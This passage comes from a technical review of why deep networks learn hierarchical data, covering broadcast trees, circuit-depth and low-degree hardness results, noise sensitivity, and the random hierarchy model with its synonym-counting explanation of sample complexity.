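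Mossel's model also assumes, unrealistically, that the learner sees every leaf of the tree. Real datasets are tiny samples of all possible photographs or sentences, and most of a photograph's close relatives would be missing. If the learner saw only a random one in a thousand leaves of the example tree, the nearest visible relative of a typical leaf would be about five levels up the tree and five back down, and the two strings would share only 0.01 per cent more letters than chance. By Janson and Mossel's result, below the Kesten–Stigum threshold no method can reconstruct letters high in the tree if the visible share of the leaves is small enough, and strings of moderate length can't make up for the missing leaves. The deep method beats tallies only below the threshold, so its advantage requires nearly complete data. Above the threshold, the root's signal survives the thinning, but the census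 still works too.

Mossel's model makes two other, less important simplifications. Every node has the same number of children, though Mossel expected most of his results to extend to random trees. Each node also has only one parent, so the model cannot represent two or more strings merging into one, as when an image combines several objects, or a caption and a picture. Mossel wanted models that allow such merging.

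### What Mossel left open

Mossel proved his two negative theorems for independent letters and extended them to the other variants, because those include independent letters as a special case. Changing the code from edge to edge and mixing letters in pairs make the tree harder to recover, but the proof that restricted algorithms fail uses neither. He conjectured that much stronger limits hold for interacting letters, even if all edges on a level share the same functions. This is plausible because interaction makes a position in a leaf's string depend on a combination of positions in each ancestor's string, and that combination can double in size with each level. A tally of one or a few positions then captures less and less of the combination. With independent letters, the leaf position depends on only one position in each ancestor's string.

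Mossel's other question was whether inferring the root requires many layers of computation in the range where counting fails. The recovery algorithm and belief propagation both reconstruct ancestors one stage after another, but this does not rule out a method with fewer stages. Moitra and colleagues have since given a partial answer for circuits in a model with 16 symbols, and Huang and Mossel (2025), in *Optimal Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees*, gave one for low-degree polynomials everywhere below the threshold. The question remains open for networks of max(0, x) units.

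## How much depth inference on a tree needs, 2019 to 2026

Mossel's separation of 2016 to 2018 restricted how an algorithm receives its labels, not how many layers it has. The number of layers matters even when the tree and λ are known exactly and nothing has to be learned. Belief propagation handles one level per step, so a tree with h levels needs at most h steps, and h is the logarithm of the number of leaves. With three children per node, 20 steps are enough for a tree with 3.5 billion leaves.

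### Belief propagation as a network

Mei (2024), in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*, turned those steps into the layers of a convolutional network. Each node stores q numbers, the logarithms of the probabilities of its q symbols given the leaves below it. For a child with stored numbers g₁, …, g_q, the message to its parent about symbol s is

log(ψ(s, 1)e^(g₁) + … + ψ(s, q)e^(g_q)),

where ψ(s, a) is the probability that a child carries a when its parent carries s. The parent adds up the messages from its children and subtracts the largest entry from all of them. Adding logarithms does the same work as multiplying the odds in the nine-leaf example.

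Most of this message passing is already a convolutional network. Nodes on one level share functions, as positions in an image share filters, and adding up the children's messages is a form of pooling. The only missing operation is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which a small network with two layers of max(0, x) units can approximate. The whole network therefore has about two nonlinear layers per level of the tree.

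Mei proved that such a network gets the logarithm of every root probability right to within δ if each small network has a width of about 4q²K²n·3^h/δ, where K² is the ratio of the largest ψ to the smallest. For the nine-leaf tree and δ = 0.1, this comes to 117,000 units, although the calculation the network performs fits on half a page. The formula guarantees that a network of polynomial size exists, but it does not estimate the size needed in practice. Mei also proved that, with two symbols and at least three children per node, the network that fits the training examples best needs at most on the order of n⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors and a power of the error. The proof assumes that this network has been found, and Mei did not analyse whether gradient descent would find it.

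The same idea explains the shape of a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, with "skip" connections between stages of equal size. Image generators use U-Nets to remove noise from a picture repeatedly until it is clean. Suppose Gaussian noise is added to the leaves of a tree, and the task is to estimate each clean leaf. Evidence about each leaf is spread over the whole tree, so belief propagation makes two passes, one up to the root and one back down.

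On the way down, a parent's message to a child must leave out that child's own contribution, or the same evidence would be counted twice. In the nine-leaf tree, the first group (+ + −) gave its middle node odds of 9 in favour of plus, which is 90 per cent. The root's odds of 2.33 include a factor of 4.56 from that node. Dividing it out leaves 0.51, the combined evidence of the other two groups, and the edge weakens this to 0.59. Multiplying by the node's own 9 gives 5.3, so the node is plus with probability 84 per cent. The 4.56 and the 9 both come from the upward pass, and in Mei's construction skip connections carry them across. The upper bound on the number of examples is about n⁸ for denoising, which is weaker than the bound for classification.

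Belief propagation uses memory at each node as well as depth. Moitra and colleagues report that Vishesh Jain, Frederic Koehler, Jingbo Liu and Mossel proved in 2019 that message passing with a fixed number of bits per node cannot work all the way down to the Kesten–Stigum threshold, even with two symbols. The simplest example of such message passing is the majority of majorities, which passes one bit per node.

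### Circuits of constant depth

Moitra and colleagues asked how far a circuit can compress the h steps. They compared three classes of circuit, all with a number of gates that grows at most as a power of n:

- AC⁰ circuits have a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ circuits also have a fixed number of layers, but their gates compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Such a gate is a neural unit whose output jumps from 0 to 1, and a majority vote is the case of equal weights.
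- NC¹ circuits have AND and OR gates with two inputs each, and their depth may grow in proportion to log n, as the height of the tree does.

Rounding errors in belief propagation could build up from level to level, so it is not obvious that an NC¹ circuit can do the computation. Moitra and colleagues avoided these errors by replacing probabilities with random guesses. For each node, a small random circuit either guesses the symbol with exactly the right probabilities or gives no answer. The full circuit counts the guesses from many independent copies.

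The proof that AC⁰ circuits cannot do meaningfully better than guessing on tall two-symbol trees works upward from the lowest level, drawing all the fresh random symbols on each level before those above. With λ = 0.8, about a fifth of the circuit's inputs become constants at the first step, and the rest become copies of their parents. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0 and becomes a constant too. After enough levels, only gates with few inputs remain, and swapping the ANDs and ORs in the bottom two layers lets two layers merge into one. Because the circuit has a fixed number of layers, on a tall enough tree it almost certainly becomes a constant before the root's symbol enters the calculation. Its advantage over guessing is therefore at most of order n^(−δ) for some δ > 0, and this bound needs no unproved assumptions.

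Generating the leaves is much easier than doing inference from them. A leaf's symbol depends only on the root and the h random choices along its path, and these have at most about 2n combinations when each choice is a single bit. An AC⁰ circuit can therefore look up every leaf's symbol. When λ = a/2^c for whole numbers a and c, the circuit samples from the process exactly. A process with h stages therefore doesn't need a generator with h layers, and depth in the data doesn't require depth in every network that handles them.

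Inference needs much less depth if the circuit can use one layer of majority gates. Moitra and colleagues cut the tree near the top, at a level with at most log₂ n nodes. A majority vote of the leaves below each node estimates its value, and a table gives the best guess of the root's value for every possible pattern of estimates. In the tree with 3.5 billion leaves, the cut comes at level 3. Each of the 27 nodes there has 129 million leaves below it, and the table has 2^27, or 134 million, entries. One layer of majority gates, one of AND gates and one of OR gates replace 20 steps of inference.

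The votes are sometimes wrong, at most one time in ten if bλ² = 11, for example. These errors don't reduce accuracy in the limit, because for large enough bλ² belief propagation on a tall tree is as accurate from badly corrupted leaves as from clean ones. So for two symbols and typical data, depth beyond a few layers does not improve accuracy well above the threshold. Moitra and colleagues conjecture that the circuit matches belief propagation for every bλ² above 1.

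That result concerns typical leaves. Moitra and colleagues also considered circuits that must find the more probable root for every arrangement of leaves, including those the process hardly ever produces. With b = 6 and λ = 0.9, far above the threshold, the leaves can be arranged so that finding the more probable root simulates any NC¹ circuit. A few layers of threshold gates then suffice only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved.

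### A tree that multiplies permutations

Below the threshold, Moitra and colleagues found a process with 16 symbols for which inferring the root is hard even on typical data. A circuit of unlimited depth can guess the root with probability at least 0.999, but beating chance by any fixed margin is as hard as any computation in NC¹.

The construction is easier to follow in a larger version with 3,600 symbols and 60,000 children per node. Each symbol is an ordered pair (σ, σ′) of permutations, taken from the 60 even permutations of five objects. With probability 2/3, a child is a random pair whose product is σ, and otherwise it is a random pair whose product is σ′. An observer reads the parent by multiplying the two permutations in each child, then taking the most common product as σ and the second most common as σ′. Because there are so many children, this succeeds at least 99 per cent of the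 time even when one child in a hundred has been misread, so errors don't accumulate up the tree.

A grandchild by itself carries no information about its grandparent, because its product is one half of a random pair. The second eigenvalue is therefore zero, so the census of a tree with two or more levels is useless for inferring the root, however many children each node has.

The hardness comes from a second way of producing the same leaves. Take a list of 2^(h+1) permutations and let the root be the pair (product of the first half, product of the second half). Each child takes one of these halves, splits it in the middle and hides the split by putting a random permutation r at the end of the first part and the inverse of r at the start of the second. After h levels, each half of a leaf's pair is a single permutation from the list multiplied by random ones. A constant-depth circuit can compute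 such leaves directly from the list. So any constant-depth circuit that guesses the root from the leaves would yield one that multiplies long lists of permutations. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this multiplication is as hard as any problem in NC¹.

The argument also covers lists that aren't random. Inserting random permutations and their inverses between neighbours turns any list into a random one and changes its product only by a known factor at the end. If a circuit is right slightly more often than chance on random lists, we can then run it on many randomized versions of the same list and take a vote over the answers.

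Like the result about atypical leaves, this one rules out threshold circuits of constant depth only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. An unconditional proof seems far off. By the best known bound of this kind, a threshold circuit with D layers needs at least n^(1+c^(−D)) wires to compute the parity of n bits, for some constant c > 1. For large D, this is barely more than n. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that only slightly stronger bounds would lead to superpolynomial ones. Moitra and colleagues conjecture that inference is as hard as NC¹ everywhere below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, but they proved it only for models of this special form.

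### The degree of a polynomial

Researchers can get around that obstacle by studying low-degree polynomials, for which they can prove unconditional bounds. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) describes how such bounds are usually used. Suppose someone hides a group of k mutually connected nodes in a random network of n nodes. An exhaustive search can find the group once k exceeds about 2 log₂ n, but every known fast algorithm needs k of the order of √n. Low-degree polynomials, such as a count of triangles, also fail when k is well below √n. Wein treats this as evidence, not proof, that fast algorithms fail there too, and discusses known counterexamples. As a working rule, a problem is probably hard if polynomials of degree well above log n cannot solve it.

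On a tree, each term of a polynomial of degree D can be any function of up to D leaves. The census has degree 1, while belief propagation can have degree n because it uses all the leaves together.

Koehler and Mossel proved in 2021 that polynomials of degree up to n^c fail to infer the root when the second eigenvalue is zero, as in the permutation model. They asked whether the same holds for ordinary processes below the threshold, where the second eigenvalue is small but positive and each leaf still carries a little information about the root.

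Huang and Mossel (2024), in *Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees*, gave a partial answer for polynomials of degree up to a constant times h, which is of order log n. For degree 1, the proof extends the calculation for the census to a sum of arbitrary terms, one per leaf. Leaves from distant branches are nearly independent, so the terms don't largely cancel, and the same factor, (bλ²)^h, limits the share of the sum's variance that the root can explain.

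Terms that combine several leaves are harder to control, because two terms can overlap in complicated ways. Huang and Mossel organise the terms by how often one has to split a set of leaves, branch by branch, until only single leaves remain. In general, the root explains at most a share

max(bλ², λ)^(h/4)

of the variance of any polynomial in their class. For four children, λ = 0.4 and 64 levels, the bound is 0.64^16, or 0.0008.

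Under this way of counting, the nine leaves of the small tree need two splits, first into three groups and then into single leaves. A block of leaves under one node needs only as many splits as it has levels, however many leaves it contains. The 2024 theorem therefore also covers any sum of arbitrary functions of separate blocks, as long as the blocks are no taller than a certain fraction of the tree. A network that analyses each such block perfectly and then only adds up the results fails, as the census does.

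In 2025, Huang and Mossel raised the bound on the degree from about log n to n^c for every process below the threshold that can reach every symbol from every other and does not cycle. The exponent c depends on b and the copying probabilities but not on the height. Just above the threshold, bλ² = 1, a polynomial of degree 1 does better than guessing on a tree of any height, whereas just below it, even a polynomial of degree n^c loses any advantage over guessing as the tree grows.

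Huang and Mossel present the tree as a counterexample to the working rule because belief propagation is fast. They suggest that the degree here reflects the depth of the computation.

If every unit in a network applies a polynomial of degree k to its weighted sum, L layers compute a polynomial of degree at most k^L, however wide they are. If the units square their input and the tree has four children per node, height h and n = 4^h leaves, reaching degree n^c takes at least 2ch layers. The number of layers must therefore grow in proportion to the height of the tree.

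This argument does not apply to ordinary networks, because max(0, x) is not a polynomial. Earlier work on compositional functions shows that a two-layer network with about n such units can multiply n inputs that are each plus or minus one, and this product has degree n. A single majority gate on an odd number n of inputs also has degree n. A two-layer network can therefore compute functions of high degree. Huang and Mossel call depth bounds for networks with max(0, x) units or majority gates notoriously difficult. Their theorem makes it plausible, but does not prove, that depth is necessary for such networks below the threshold.

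The range in which depth matters also depends on the number of symbols. With two symbols, depth cannot help below the threshold, because every method fails there. Allan Sly proved in 2009 that the same is true of three symbols if each node has enough children, and that with five or more symbols the root can still be recoverable below the threshold.

### Two symbols, two children

In November 2026, Garnier-Brun and colleagues examined the opposite case, a tree with two symbols and two children per node, where belief propagation does little better than the census. A child differs from its parent with probability p = (1 − λ)/2, and the census works when p is below the threshold of 0.146.

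Much of the error is unavoidable. If exactly one of the root's two edges flips, the root's two children disagree, and even an observer who saw both directly could only guess the root's value at random. Together with the rare case in which both edges flip, this gives every method an error of at least p.

Below that point, the census and belief propagation give the same answer for every possible input on trees with up to eight leaves. With 16 leaves and p = 0.1, they differ only when the census is tied. Suppose one half of the tree has six pluses and two minuses, with one minus in each of its two groups of four. The other half has six minuses and two pluses, with both pluses in the same group of four, so the census is tied at eight each. Belief propagation gives the first half slightly more weight because its two groups agree with each other, and it puts the probability of a plus root at 59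 per cent. Breaking such ties lowers the error over all possible inputs from 14.7 to 14.6 per cent.

The difference grows as the tree gets taller and is largest at intermediate flip probabilities, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues doubt that experiments would easily detect a deeper network's gain on this tree.

They also worked out how many examples a linear classifier needs as a function of the flip probability. With unlimited data, the classifier gives all leaves the same weight, since swapping two branches of the tree doesn't change the process. With few examples, its weights follow the average of the training trees, after flipping those with a minus root to plus.

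Comparing a new tree with one training tree, leaf by leaf, produces a third tree that records where the two agree. This is also a broadcast tree, with λ² in place of λ, so a census of its leaves works only if 2λ⁴ is above 1. This holds for p below 0.080, where the number of examples needed to beat guessing stays bounded however tall the tree is. For p between 0.080 and 0.146, the number grows as n^(1 − 2 log₂(2λ²)). At p = 0.1 the exponent is 0.29, and the formula gives fewer than 80 examples for a tree with 65,536 leaves.

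If training only weakly penalises large weights, the error rises again when the number of examples is comparable to n, because the classifier starts to fit accidental patterns. The error falls back to the census's error only with many more examples. Simulations on trees with up to 65,536 leaves agree with the calculation, which approximates all fluctuations other than the census as Gaussian.

Depth has so little room to help on this tree because the rules at each level don't hide the root from simple counts.

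### Nested functions of independent inputs

One way to hide the label is to make the inputs independent. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, place independent inputs at the leaves of a tree and compute the label from them by nested functions. This is the setting of compositional functions, with a known input distribution.

Let X be a random input, and let Y be a copy of X in which each entry is kept with probability ρ and otherwise redrawn. The correlation between the labels of X and Y measures how well the label withstands noise. It is 1 if the noise never changes the label, and near 0 if the noise makes the two labels almost unrelated.

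Any function of plus and minus ones is a sum of products of inputs, and a product of k inputs has a correlation of ρ^k between X and Y. Let ε be the share of the function's variance that comes from products of two or more inputs, so that 1 − ε comes from single inputs. The correlation after one function is then at most

(1 − ε)ρ + ερ².

This value is below ρ if ε is positive and ρ is between 0 and 1. In a tree, the functions on one level receive disjoint sets of inputs, so the value replaces ρ on the next level.

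The majority of three inputs is a good test, because it is close to linear:

maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The three single terms account for three quarters of the variance and the product for one quarter, so ε = ¼. The exact correlation is ¾ρ + ¼ρ³, slightly below the general bound. The table shows the exact correlation and the bound at successive levels of a tree of majorities, starting from ρ = 0.9, which means flipping one input in twenty.

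| Levels | Inputs | Bound on the correlation | Exact correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.878 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.739 | 0.549 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.456 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.053 | 0.010 |

The decline is slow at first and then settles at a factor of about 1 − ε per level. Researchers had long known this for majorities. Li and Mossel showed that almost any choice of functions behaves the same way. The functions need not be identical or balanced, as long as each is at least a fixed distance from linear.

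For functions with a continuous range of outputs, being far from linear is not enough. Li and Mossel give the example of cos(πx₁) on one level and arccos(x₁)/π on the next. Both are clearly nonlinear, but the second undoes the first, so a tree of any even height returns its first input unchanged. The theorem for such functions therefore requires that the output not be too close to any sum of separate functions of the individual inputs, even nonlinear ones.

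Noise sensitivity limits how well low-degree polynomials can predict the label. The correlation between a degree-D polynomial and the label is at most ρ^(−D/2) times the square root of the noisy correlation. For the 20-level tree of majorities, this bound is 0.17 for polynomials of degree at most 10. To keep a fixed correlation as the tree grows, the degree must grow as a power of n, as it must below the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

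### Why depth gives no protection

A deep network can represent the tree of majorities with a handful of units per node, but Li and Mossel's result on gradient descent suggests that the limits on polynomials are not another argument for depth. The result combines noise sensitivity with a 2022 theorem by Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues.

The network is fully connected, with any number of layers, and training adds a little random noise to every step. The input has 2n entries, of which only n affect the label. The random starting weights favour no entry over any other, so the network has to learn from the gradient which entries matter and how they are grouped. If the label is sensitive to noise, the same function applied to a different selection or order of entries gives an almost unrelated label. Averaged over all possible selections and orders, the gradient carries very little information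 about the right one, and the added noise hides it.

In the formal statement, E is the number of weights, t the number of steps, γ the step size, A the largest gradient the procedure allows and σ the size of the noise. The network does no better than guessing as long as

γ t √E A (1 − δ)^(h − C)

is much smaller than σ. Here δ is any number below ε, and C is a constant that depends on ε, δ and ρ. The number of layers doesn't appear. A deep network and a shallow one with the same number of weights face the same limit.

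The severity of the limit depends on ε. For majorities, the last factor shrinks roughly as 0.75^h, or n^(−0.26), and is about 1/300 at 20 levels. A fully connected network with 7 billion inputs has at least 7 billion weights, so √E is already above 80,000, and the condition excludes training only if the steps are tiny compared with the noise. Li and Mossel note that the bound is only polynomial in n whenever ε is below 1. There is also reason not to expect more than a polynomial bound for majorities, because each input of the majority tree has a correlation of 2^(−h), about n^(−0.63), with the label, and polynomially many examples are enough to detect it.

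When ε = 1, the functions have no linear part, as with the parity of two bits. The correlation then squares at every level, so a ten-level binary tree of parities reduces ρ = 0.9 to 0.9^1024, or about 10^(−47). No fully connected network of feasible size, deep or shallow, can learn this label by noisy gradient descent in a feasible time.

Li and Mossel also proved a superpolynomial bound that holds for every positive ε, but for a harder task called agnostic learning, in which the labels need not follow any tree exactly and the learner must do almost as well as the best tree. If the tree's inputs are n^(1/3) hidden bits out of n and its height is proportional to log n, any algorithm that uses only averages over the data needs at least about n^(log n/log log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. This leaves open how hard the same trees are to learn from labels that follow them exactly.

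These results don't settle the case against deep learning, for two reasons. The starting weights don't depend on the order of the inputs, so the gradient-descent theorem doesn't cover a convolutional network whose filters already match the groups of the tree. The inputs are also independent, whereas in the broadcast process siblings agree more often than chance, which lets Mossel's recovery algorithm find the groups without labels. Li and Mossel add that the existing proofs of success for gradient descent on tree-structured data all lie in the range that corresponds to noise stability, above the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

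## The random hierarchy model, 2023 to 2026

For most trees of nested functions, Li and Mossel's limit on gradient descent grows only as a power of n, so it does not rule out that networks can succeed. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) compared how many training examples shallow and deep networks need to learn one such tree, the random hierarchy model. Its hidden features each have several interchangeable forms.

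### Classes, features and synonyms

The process starts from one of n_c classes and replaces it with one of m groups of b features, chosen at random. It then replaces each feature with one of that feature's own m groups of b lower-level features, and continues for h levels in total, which gives n = b^h leaves. Every level has its own alphabet of q features.

A random draw, made once before any data are generated, assigns m groups to each feature. Cagnetta and colleagues call the groups assigned to the same feature synonyms. No group can belong to two features of the same level or to two classes, so anyone who knew the rules could work back from the leaves to the class without error. In the broadcast process, by contrast, random flips limit the accuracy of even belief propagation.

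Here is a small set of rules with two classes, b = 2, h = 2, m = 3 and q = 3:

| Symbol | Its three groups |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB, AC, BA |
| Class 2 | BC, CB, CC |
| A | xx, xy, zy |
| B | yx, yz, zz |
| C | xz, yy, zx |

The model generates an example of class 1 by choosing one of the class's groups, say AC, then a group for A, say zy, and one for C, say xz. The data point is zyxz. The label can be recovered from it because zy can only come from A, xz only from C, and AC only from class 1. Changing a single leaf can change the label. For example, replacing the first letter with y gives yyxz, which comes from CC and so belongs to class 2.

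Class 1 has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 data points, with one factor of m for each node above the leaves. In general, a class has m^((n−1)/(b−1)) data points, which is exponential in n.

Most of the experiments used b = 2 and n_c = q = m. In that case every sequence of n leaves is a valid data point and the leaves are independent, as in Li and Mossel's setting. The inputs alone then contain no information about the hierarchy, so a network can learn it only with the help of the labels.

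### Two layers against many

Cagnetta and colleagues trained each network to near-zero training loss by gradient descent on random batches, and averaged the results over ten random sets of rules. They made the networks wide enough that extra units no longer helped, so the comparison reflects sample complexity rather than what a small network can represent.

They tested fully connected two-layer networks on trees with b = h = 2 and applied a lenient standard, an error of at most 70 per cent of the error from random guessing. Even so, as the alphabet grew, the number of examples these networks needed grew in proportion to the whole data set, n_c · m^((n−1)/(b−1)). Networks deeper than the hierarchy had to meet a much stricter standard, a tenth of the guessing error. Convolutional networks with h + 1 layers, whose filters matched the groups of the tree, met it with about

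n_c · m^h

examples, whatever the size of the alphabet. Since n = b^h, the factor m^h equals n^(log m/log b), a power of the input length.

With b = 2 and m = n_c = 8, the two formulas give these numbers:

| Levels h | Leaves n | Whole data set | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 |

The two-layer experiments cover only trees of the size in the first row, where the formulas differ by a factor of m. The much larger gaps in the lower rows come from extending the two-layer formula to taller trees, which is plausible but unproven. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network trained layer by layer needs only about m^h examples, but they still call the separation from shallow networks a conjecture.

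Matching the filters to the tree helps but isn't essential. Deep fully connected networks, which must learn which leaves belong together, needed about b^h times as many examples as networks with matched filters. For h = 3 and m = n_c = 8, that is about 33,000 examples, still far below 16.8 million.

A deep network failed when it could not learn features. If a very wide network starts with its weights scaled in a certain way, its features barely change during training. In this lazy regime, the network becomes a kernel, a fixed-feature method, in the limit of infinite width. Cagnetta and colleagues tested such a network, with the same matched, layered design, on trees with two levels. Its error stayed well above zero even when the training set included nearly all the data. With few examples, its learning curve followed that of the ordinary deep network, because a kernel can also use simple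 correlations between parts of the input and the label. But it could not turn those correlations into features for the next level.

### Finding synonyms by counting

An efficient learner would first work out which groups of leaves are synonyms. It could then replace each group with a single symbol, which shortens the input from b^h to b^(h−1) symbols, and repeat the step until only the class remains.

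To check whether trained networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues took an input x, swapped all its groups at one level for random synonyms to get x′, and compared the activity f_k of layer k on the two. Their measure, synonymic sensitivity, is

average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖² ÷ average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²,

where y is an unrelated input. A value near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer as much as swapping the whole input does, and 0 means that it changes nothing.

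With few training examples, the second layer's sensitivity to synonym swaps was close to 1. It dropped towards 0 at about n_c · m^h examples, where the test error also dropped, for every combination of parameters tested. On trees with h = 3 and m = n_c = q = 8, the layers from the second upward were insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, those from the third upward to swaps one level higher, and so on. The first layer generally can't be insensitive to swaps unless m is at most b + 1, because a weighted sum otherwise has too few weights to give the synonyms within each set the same value.

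The labels provide the clue to which groups are synonyms. In the small example above, the two classes have 54 data points between them. The number that start with each group is as follows:

| First group | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| xx, xy or zy | 6 each | 0 |
| yx, yz or zz | 3 each | 3 each |
| xz, yy or zx | 0 | 6 each |

The learner can use the counts to sort the nine groups into the sets for A, B and C, although it never sees those symbols. Two synonyms always have equal counts, because swapping one for the other changes nothing higher in the tree. Groups that aren't synonyms usually have different counts, because the rules are random.

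The differences between the counts are smaller on a taller tree. A learner sees only a sample of the data, so the number of examples it needs follows from comparing these differences with the random fluctuations due to sampling.

The first is the signal. For a given class and a given position, a path of h choices leads from the class down to one group of leaves, and there are m^h such paths. They end in m · q different groups, so each group receives m^h/(mq) paths on average. If the paths were independent, this number would vary from group to group by about its square root, a relative variation of

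(m^h/(mq))^(−1/2).

The second is the sampling noise. Among P training examples, about P/(n_c · m · q) belong to the given class and show the given group in that position. The relative error of such a count is

(P/(n_c · m · q))^(−1/2).

The differences between groups are as large as the noise when the number of examples P equals n_c · m^h, and they stand out from it when P is larger. This estimate treats the paths as independent. They aren't, but the full calculation gives the same result when m and n_c are large.

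For h = 3 and m = n_c = q = 8, each class has 512 paths leading to 64 groups, an average of 8 per group, give or take 2.8. With 4,096 examples, each combination of class and group appears about 8 times, also give or take 2.8. With 512 examples, each combination would appear once on average, and the noise would hide the signal.

Once a network has replaced the lowest-level groups with their symbols, the remaining tree has only h − 1 levels and is easier to learn. The same calculation then gives 512 examples instead of 4,096. This explains why the networks learned to ignore synonyms at all levels at the same training-set size.

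Gradient descent can do this counting, as Cagnetta and colleagues showed by analysing a two-layer network that receives only the first group of each input. In the first step, the weight that a hidden unit assigns to a group changes by a sum over the classes. Each term is the share of examples that have both this group and this class, minus the share expected if group and class were independent, multiplied by a random number fixed for that unit and class. Synonyms have the same true shares, so with enough data their weights change by the same amount. In simulations, the hidden layer began to respond the same way to synonyms at n_c · m^h examples, as predicted. A two-layer network is therefore enough for one level, and depth is needed to repeat the step for further levels.

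Synonyms can be identified more reliably from the differences for all n_c classes together than from the difference for one class, so fewer examples are enough. Cagnetta and colleagues trained a network layer by layer with about √n_c · m^h examples, or roughly 1,450 in the worked case, by alternating single gradient steps with a clustering algorithm. They left open whether ordinary training of all layers at once can do as well.

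### When the labels give no clue

If this explanation is right, deep networks should fail once the lower levels no longer correlate with the class. Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules under which every group appears equally often in every class, at every level. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, the task is the parity problem. Convolutional networks matched to the tree then did little better than guessing on trees with two and three levels, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all the data.

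The target was still compositional and the networks were still deep, so hierarchy alone did not make the task learnable. The experiment fits Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture that gradient-based training of deep networks works only when a shallow method can already predict the target slightly better than chance. In the random hierarchy model, random rules make this weak prediction possible at every level.

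Single leaves correlate too weakly with the class for a count of leaf symbols to identify it reliably, even if each symbol at each position has its own weight. When n_c = q = m and b = 2, single leaves explain roughly (b/m)^h of the variation in the class. This is between 1 and 2 per cent for m = 8 and three levels, and it shrinks with every further level. By this measure, typical rules with m above b fall below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, although Gaitonde and colleagues place the experiments on this model above it. But the threshold applies to a single tree, and a learner that combines many labelled trees can still detect the correlations because they shrink only as a power of n.

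### Blank spaces and small shifts

The scattering networks of 2012 were built to tolerate small shifts and deformations, but in the random hierarchy model every leaf has a fixed place. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added tolerance to shifts by making the data sparse. Each feature sits at a random place in a stretch of s₀ + 1 positions, and the other s₀ are blank. At the next level, a blank produces only blanks. Moving a feature within its stretch doesn't change the class, just as moving a line slightly doesn't change what a drawing shows.

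An input now has (b(s₀ + 1))^h positions, of which only b^h carry information. With b = 2, s₀ = 1 and three levels, 8 positions out of 64 are not blank. Tomasini and Wyart measured the number of examples needed by two kinds of deep network, both with filters that match the tree, up to a factor that doesn't depend on s₀:

- A convolutional network needs (s₀ + 1)² · n_c · m^h.
- A locally connected network, which learns separate filters for each position, needs (s₀ + 1)^h · n_c · m^h.

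For s₀ = 1 and six levels, blanks therefore multiply the number of training examples needed by 4 for the first network and by 64 for the second. The second factor arises because a weight attached to one input position receives a feature only if the random placement put one there at each of the h levels, which happens in one example out of (s₀ + 1)^h. Tomasini and Wyart did not find an explanation for the square in the first formula.

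For inputs of a fixed length, however, sparse data are easier to learn, because more blanks mean fewer levels. With 64 positions, b = 2 and m = 4, a locally connected network needs about 23 times as many examples with no blanks (six levels) as with s₀ = 1 (three levels).

The networks began to ignore small shifts at the same training-set size at which they began to ignore synonyms, and their test error dropped at that size too. The same happened in fully connected networks and standard image classifiers. All the shifted versions of all the synonyms of one hidden feature have the same correlation with the class, so a network that groups them by that correlation learns to ignore shifts and synonym swaps together. This could explain an earlier finding that image classifiers less sensitive to smooth deformations of a photograph also make fewer errors. Tomasini and Wyart could not test on photographs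 whether ignoring synonyms also goes with fewer errors, because nobody had a way to swap the synonyms in a photograph.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Most language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to let each position draw on information from all the others. They usually learn to predict the next symbol instead of a class. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks to predict the last leaf of a random hierarchy from all the other leaves.

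The useful clue here is the correlation between the last leaf and groups of leaves elsewhere in the input. On average its square shrinks by a factor of m for every link on the path through the tree that connects them. Suppose the last leaf and a distant group have their closest common ancestor ℓ + 1 levels above the leaves. The path goes up ℓ + 1 links from the last leaf and down ℓ links to the group's parent. To identify the group's synonyms from this correlation, a learner needs about

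q · m^(2ℓ+1)/(1 − f)

examples, where f = m/q^(b−1) is the fraction of possible groups that the rules allow.

A convolutional network can take a shortcut. The rules on a level are the same at every position, and so are the network's filters. Once the network has learned the synonyms in the group nearest the last leaf, where the correlation is strongest, it knows them everywhere. It can then look for correlations with hidden symbols higher in the tree, which are only ℓ + 2 links away, and the exponent 2ℓ + 1 becomes ℓ + 2. For b = 2, q = 16 and m = 4, the two formulas give:

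| ℓ | Without shared filters | With shared filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

These numbers also predict how quickly the loss approaches its lowest possible value. With the same parameters, cutting the remaining gap to a tenth should take a transformer 100 times as many examples and a convolutional network 10 times as many. Experiments on trees with four levels agreed with the predicted rates for several values of q and m. The loss fell in steps, and after each step the network used a stretch of input b times as long as before.

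To test whether shared filters were responsible, the researchers also trained locally connected networks. These kept pace with the convolutional networks for the first two steps, then slowed and followed the transformers' curve. All the networks compared were four layers deep, so the experiment tests the design of deep networks, not the value of depth. The convolutional network's filters also matched the groups of the tree exactly, an advantage that real data rarely offer.

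### Sentences with varying trees

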